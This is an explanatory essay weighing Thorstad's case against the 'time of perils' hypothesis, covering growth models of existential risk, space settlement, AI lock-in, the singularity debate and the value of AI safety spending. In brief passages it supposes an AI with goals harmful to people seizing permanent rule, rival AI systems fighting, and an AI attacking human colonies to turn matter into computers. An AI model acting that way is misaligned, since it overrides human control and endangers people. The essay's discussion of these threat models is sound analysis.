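δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

If x stays the same, new technology always raises the risk. At first the government gives up nothing, because people are poor and value consumption highly. Once people are wealthy enough, the government keeps lowering x, and the risk falls while consumption still grows. With steady technological growth and optimal policy, humanity has some chance of escaping man-made catastrophe forever if and only if γ is above 1, as many economic estimates suggest it is. When γ is exactly 1, the risk eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, so a catastrophe is certain in the end.

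Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with growth of 2% a year, a γ of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year. With these values, risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With these settings the risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, and takes about 1,800 years to reach 0.01% a century. Humanity would probably survive this slow decline, because the risk starts below 20% a century and falls gradually. If it stayed at 20% for that long, a cut today would be worth little. If a natural risk of 0.01% a century then limits the length of the future, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth roughly 100v at constant value, comparable to Thorstad's figures for two to five perilous centuries. The decline could therefore be fast and deep enough, but Trammell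 and Aschenbrenner chose some of these settings to make the illustration clear, so the result isn't a forecast.

The new model answers Thorstad's objection about consumption, since technology now drives the risk directly. It does much less to answer the asteroid example. The condition β > α means that society can always reduce risk by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety, which the example gives reason to doubt. If the condition fails, catastrophe is unavoidable in this model unless consumption falls to zero.

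The objection about poor decisions also still largely applies. In the model, risk can fall even if the government cares little about the distant future, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that competition between countries or lasting policy failure could prevent this.

Bad policy can also reverse their conclusion about speed. In one of their examples, safeguards improve at a fixed pace regardless of technology, so humanity has a chance of surviving if technology grows slowly but none if it grows faster. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a delay in AI development that developers use for safety research, which makes later systems safer. In one scenario based on forecasters' judgments, such a delay reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

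The argument for speed is also weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each invention carries a fixed one-off risk, as in Russian roulette, developing the same inventions sooner doesn't change the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. If running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, speed raises the risk. Good policy makes speed helpful in more cases, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once.

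In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, this rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

### Space settlement

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation must become spacefaring, and Elon Musk gives survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. On a single planet, one catastrophe can kill everyone. If people live on six planets, each with an independent 20% risk of such a catastrophe per century, the chance that all six are wiped out in the same century is 0.2^6, or about 0.006%. Survivors could also resettle the planets where everyone had died.

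The calculation holds only if disasters strike each planet independently. If a twentieth of that 20% comes from disasters that would reach every planet, the total risk cannot fall below 1% a century, however many planets people settle.

Thorstad thinks the most feared disasters would spread between planets. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural risks make up only about 0.06% of Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century. Pessimists worry far more about engineered pandemics and hostile AI. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would defeat a machine powerful enough to control all life on Earth, and he thinks people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet. He accepts that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat, but spreading that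 far would take many millennia.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that smaller distances also offer protection. War between planets would be slow, difficult and probably pointless. Hostile AI could still spread by radio, but somebody would have to receive the signal. Some groups would settle new planets to get away from Earth and would work hard to block contact. Most settlements might perish, but if there were enough of them, a few isolated survivors could give humanity a long future.

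Readers of Rendall's post objected that an automated killer probe is much easier to send than a colony, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that only an attacker with strange motives would attack a hermit colony, and that the defenders might see the probe coming. But one critic pointed out that an AI would have equally little reason to kill isolated islanders on Earth. If it wanted to turn all available matter into computers, it would have a reason to attack both the colony and the islanders. Distance may make an attack harder, but people can already live far from human affairs on Earth.

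Settlement looks more useful against pandemics. Another reader noted that a colony need not be fully independent, as long as it can outlast the disaster and then return to Earth. A journey of several months would also act as a quarantine, unless someone carried the pathogen on purpose. The colony would still have to maintain advanced technology without supplies from Earth, and nobody knows how soon that will be possible. Even if settlement eliminated the risk from pandemics, most of the danger would remain, since Ord attributes only about three percentage points of this century's risk to engineered pandemics and about ten to AI.

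### The chance that something works

A week later, in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall made a broader case against Thorstad. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds this far too pessimistic. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, but others may come only once. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, or if such AI turns out to be impossible, much of that risk may disappear.

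This is a good reason not to project this century's risk forward unchanged. It does not by itself show that the total will become very low, because new inventions may bring new one-off dangers. Rendall gives a 5–10% chance that something (AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development) will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he replied that the figure was his subjective judgement.

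Rendall also objects that most catastrophes would leave survivors. Nuclear war might destroy civilisation without ending the species, and climate change could affect people and animals for thousands of years. These possibilities are a reason to care about the long-term future, but they don't show that preventing extinction has astronomical value.

David Bernard attempted a more systematic assessment for Rethink Priorities. He examined a version of the time of perils in which AI first creates much of the danger and then ends it, and listed 18 premises that an argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable might need. He thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and that anyone relying on it alone must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. If each premise independently had a 50% chance of being true, the probability that all 18 were true would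 be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns that the premises are probably correlated and that some may be unnecessary.

These figures are also too low as estimates of whether risk will fall. Six of the premises concern the present danger, which pessimists already accept, and two concern moral assumptions that Thorstad grants. Only five are about AI lowering risk and keeping it low. If each of those five has a 50% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is about 3%. At 75% each, it is about 24%. Bernard leaves space settlement and other routes that don't depend on AI for later research. Any chance that one of them would succeed where AI failed makes it more likely that risk will fall.

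## Whether AI would end the danger, and what follows for priorities

For many pessimists, the most convincing route to safety is AI rather than wisdom, wealth or space settlement. They regard AI as the largest danger this century, but they expect it to end the time of perils if humanity survives its arrival. Footnote 7 of *High risk, low reward* mentions Nick Bostrom's suggestion that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. It sets the argument aside on the grounds that a reply would raise too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper.

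On an online forum, one reader objected that AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. The reader said Thorstad had left out the strongest argument and then drawn conclusions as if he had refuted the hypothesis. Another reader replied that a paper should be about one thing, and that Thorstad had covered the arguments most common in academic writing.

The models apply whatever makes the risk fall, so this objection doesn't undermine them. It is a bigger problem for the paper's practical conclusions, because a pessimist who expects AI to end the danger can accept every equation and still think that reducing risk now has astronomical value.

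### How AI could keep risk low

Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could stop arms races, forbid dangerous research and watch for new pathogens everywhere. Human governments have never had this much control or kept power for very long, because leaders die, successors change course and rivals conquer them.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work humans can, would remove these causes of decay. People could store an exact record of an institution's values, with many backups and error correction. AI systems that share those values could run the institution, and new copies could replace any that failed. If no rival were strong enough to overthrow it, such an institution might last for millions of years or more.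 Researchers call this "lock-in". *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, under which an AGI singleton whose values never change has locked those values in.

AI could also lower risk without a single ruler. It might design vaccines within days, find and repair flaws in software, or help rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty. But to keep risk low, these defences would have to work against every future weapon as well as today's.

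The case for very long stability, or lock-in, is still thin. The writer Holden Karnofsky thinks this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

AI could also keep the risk high. It would probably speed up the invention of weapons and make expert knowledge easier to get. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and a similar group with capable AI might get further. If several states or companies control powerful AI systems with different goals, those systems could fight. An authority strong enough to prevent all this would be dangerous too. If it served a dictator, or an AI with goals harmful to people,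 its permanent rule would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Whether safety requires an intelligence explosion

Thorstad answered the AI argument briefly in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said people often concede his other objections but argue that AI, if it doesn't kill us, will become clever enough to remove all other risks. In his view, they need to explain where such powers would come from, and they usually appeal to the singularity hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans.

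Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt this. The first is that the growth in question is extreme, which puts the burden of proof on those who predict it. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Fast growth also often stops. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

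His other reasons concern what might slow the growth:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because spending on research rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity.
- A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster.
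- Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains.

The last of these is now weaker. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and one now exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. At that rate, it would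 grow a thousandfold in three years. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

It is less clear whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Thorstad doubts that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and neither the fast growth so far nor these conflicting reports show that it will.

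In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author defend both a strong and a weak version of the singularity hypothesis. They think the weak version is almost as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that the weak version drops both the accelerating growth and the vast superiority over humans, so it is a different claim and needs its own discussion. The AI Futures Project, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also argues against the views that AI progress faces strict "speed limits" and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

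The time of perils hypothesis doesn't need AI to develop this fast, however. The value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the risk at 20% until the perilous period ends, is:

| Later risk per century | One perilous century | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 1.3v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 128v |
| One in a million | 20,000v | 16,000v | 12,800v |

If AI takes three centuries to end the danger instead of one, the cut loses about a third of its value. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.01%, the cut loses 99% of its value. The safety must also last. If AI lowers the risk to 0.01% after this century but the risk returns to 20% after a hundred centuries, the cut is worth only about 2v.

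The pace of AI progress matters much less than how low the risk becomes and how long it stays there. If slower progress eventually led to lasting institutions, Thorstad could be wrong about the time of perils even if he is right about the singularity. A singularity might also fail to end the danger, because very powerful AI systems could keep fighting or inventing weapons. Thorstad's demand for an explanation remains reasonable, but the explanation must show how any system could control every serious risk for something like a million years.

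Short timelines also strengthen the pessimist's case for reducing existential risk. If AI lowers the risk to 0.01% per century after this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200v when that risk is 20%, but only 20v when it is 2%.

### A danger that may come only once

Some of Thorstad's critics think measuring AI risk by the century is misleading because the main danger may come only once, during the transition to advanced AI, as Rendall also suggested.

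One participant in an online debate compared this to raising a sail on a boat, where somebody may fall overboard during the attempt but everyone is safe afterwards. Suppose the attempt carries a 50% risk and nobody knows when it will happen. The participant used a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, which gives a one in three chance that the attempt comes in the next century, so the risk in that century is about 17%. In the tenth century from now, the risk is still about 1.3% if humanity survives that long. Yet humanity has an even chance of surviving indefinitely, because it only has to make the attempt once.

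A sceptic replied that societies are always in transition, and asked why the current transition should end in near-total safety when nuclear weapons left a lasting danger. The participant accepted that a lasting risk of about 1% would rule out a very long future. But he thought some arrangement with very low risk probably exists, and that people would search hard for it. He said what matters is whether we have any real chance of reaching it, even a small one.

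### Background risk

Even if the danger from AI comes only once, a background risk from other dangers may remain. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe often assume that humanity will then have a very long future, although something else may well destroy it first.

Thorstad's main example is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagine spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, and assume that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On their most favourable estimate, each year of life saved costs about 13 cents. When Thorstad adds an existential risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50, and then to $250 if the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. He puts the cost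 of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life saved.

He identifies a related mistake in a calculation of Bostrom's. Bostrom considers a future of 10^16 lives over a billion years, and values a cut of one in a hundred million in the risk of losing it at a hundred million lives. This sounds like a tiny change. But for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. (The remaining mistake is to assume that future populations will be as large as resources allow, when birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer.)

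Suppose the total risk is 20% in every century and AI accounts for half of it. Removing the danger from AI this century is worth 0.5v, and removing it forever is worth only 5v, because the other 10% remains. If AI would have been dangerous only this century, removing that danger is worth 1v. But if the risk from all causes falls to 0.01% per century after this one, removing the same danger is worth about 1,000v.

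A permanent ban on advanced AI would remove the danger from AI but also give up its help against other risks, so in the example with a constant 20% risk, the ban would be worth 5v. Making AI safe could be worth far more if AI then lowered those other risks.

A delay is a different matter. If other dangers carry a 1% risk per century, waiting a century costs about 1% of the value of the safe future. That is worth paying if the delay lowers the danger from AI by more than about one percentage point. (This assumes that policy is good enough to use the time well, a condition on which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results about speed also depend.)

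### Three cases for work on AI safety

The argument from astronomical future value is only one reason to work on AI safety. It requires that the work lower the risk, and that AI or something else bring total existential risk very low and keep it there. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that longtermists usually name AI as the leading existential risk, so doubts about that risk weaken the wider case for longtermism and make other causes relatively more attractive. The same doubts may also weaken the case that AI would end the danger, since an AI too limited to threaten humanity is probably too limited to protect it for a million years.

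Another reason is that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million people now alive in expectation, however short the future may be. *High risk, low reward* acknowledges that its arguments do little against measures whose benefits to living people already justify the cost. Pessimism creates no paradox here, because the same relative cut in risk saves more present lives when the risk is higher. A 10% cut saves 160 million in expectation if the risk is 20%, and 16 million if it is 2%.

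Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think governments should rely on this kind of case. They argue that the longtermist argument would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which democratic governments cannot accept. Standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

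Charles Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. The 1% of GDP that Leigh cites from this work is a minimum for most of the model's scenarios. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

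The effectiveness of the spending is the weak point. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2023) praised an earlier version of the paper for its boldness but noted "huge uncertainty" about the underlying parameters.

A policy can also pass Jones's test without being the best use of money. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the American figure. Counting only present lives, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would match bed nets only if it cost no more than $40 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate is that a billion dollars buys a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $12,500 per present life saved. That would be excellent value for a government but worse than bed nets for a donor. If the true chance is three times as high, AI safety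 would save present lives for less than bed nets do.

Thorstad draws the same distinction between useful work and the best available work. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with the bioethicists Pierson and Gibert, he praises effective altruists for warning about pandemics before Covid-19, but says that preventing malaria may be more valuable once we set aside the claims about humanity's entire future. He goes further on AI, calling the focus on existential risk a mistake. He thinks lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud, deepfake pornography and military uses. Pierson answered that there seemed to be ample support, such as academic jobs and grants, for work on AI's other risks.

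AI safety work might also improve the future without making it any longer. If AI could lock in values or institutions, influencing which ones might matter enormously. Suppose that some action makes every future century 10% better. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the action is worth 0.4v. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, it is worth about 800v. *High risk, low reward* suggests that its models reduce the value of such efforts too, since a better future is worth less if it will probably be short. The case for such work therefore has the same main weakness as the argument from astronomical value.

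### Longtermism, demandingness and discounting

One of Thorstad's three broader philosophical conclusions concerns longtermism. Preventing existential catastrophe is one of the main examples Greaves and MacAskill use to defend it. Thorstad argues that if risk is high and will stay high, this example may no longer support their view in many decisions. He sees a dilemma for longtermists, because it is harder to find ways to improve the future if they are optimistic about it, and less important to preserve it if they are pessimistic.

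Philosophers who complain that consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results, demands too much of us usually have duties to the poor in mind. Longtermism seems to make these demands heavier and stranger, because it may require people to neglect present poverty and injustice for the sake of distant generations. High and lasting existential risk would weaken that requirement, leaving consequentialists with the older problem of how much we owe to people alive now.

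Many philosophers reject pure time preference, which treats a benefit as less important merely because it comes later. But it is reasonable to discount a benefit that may never arrive, and Thorstad points out that existential risk gives critics of longtermism this reason to discount the future. A constant risk of 20% a century acts like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. This is far below the several per cent that economists commonly use, but it is enough to reduce the value of an endless future to that of four centuries. If AI brought the risk down to 0.01% a century, the rate would fall to about 0.0001% a year, and the far future would regain nearly all its weight.
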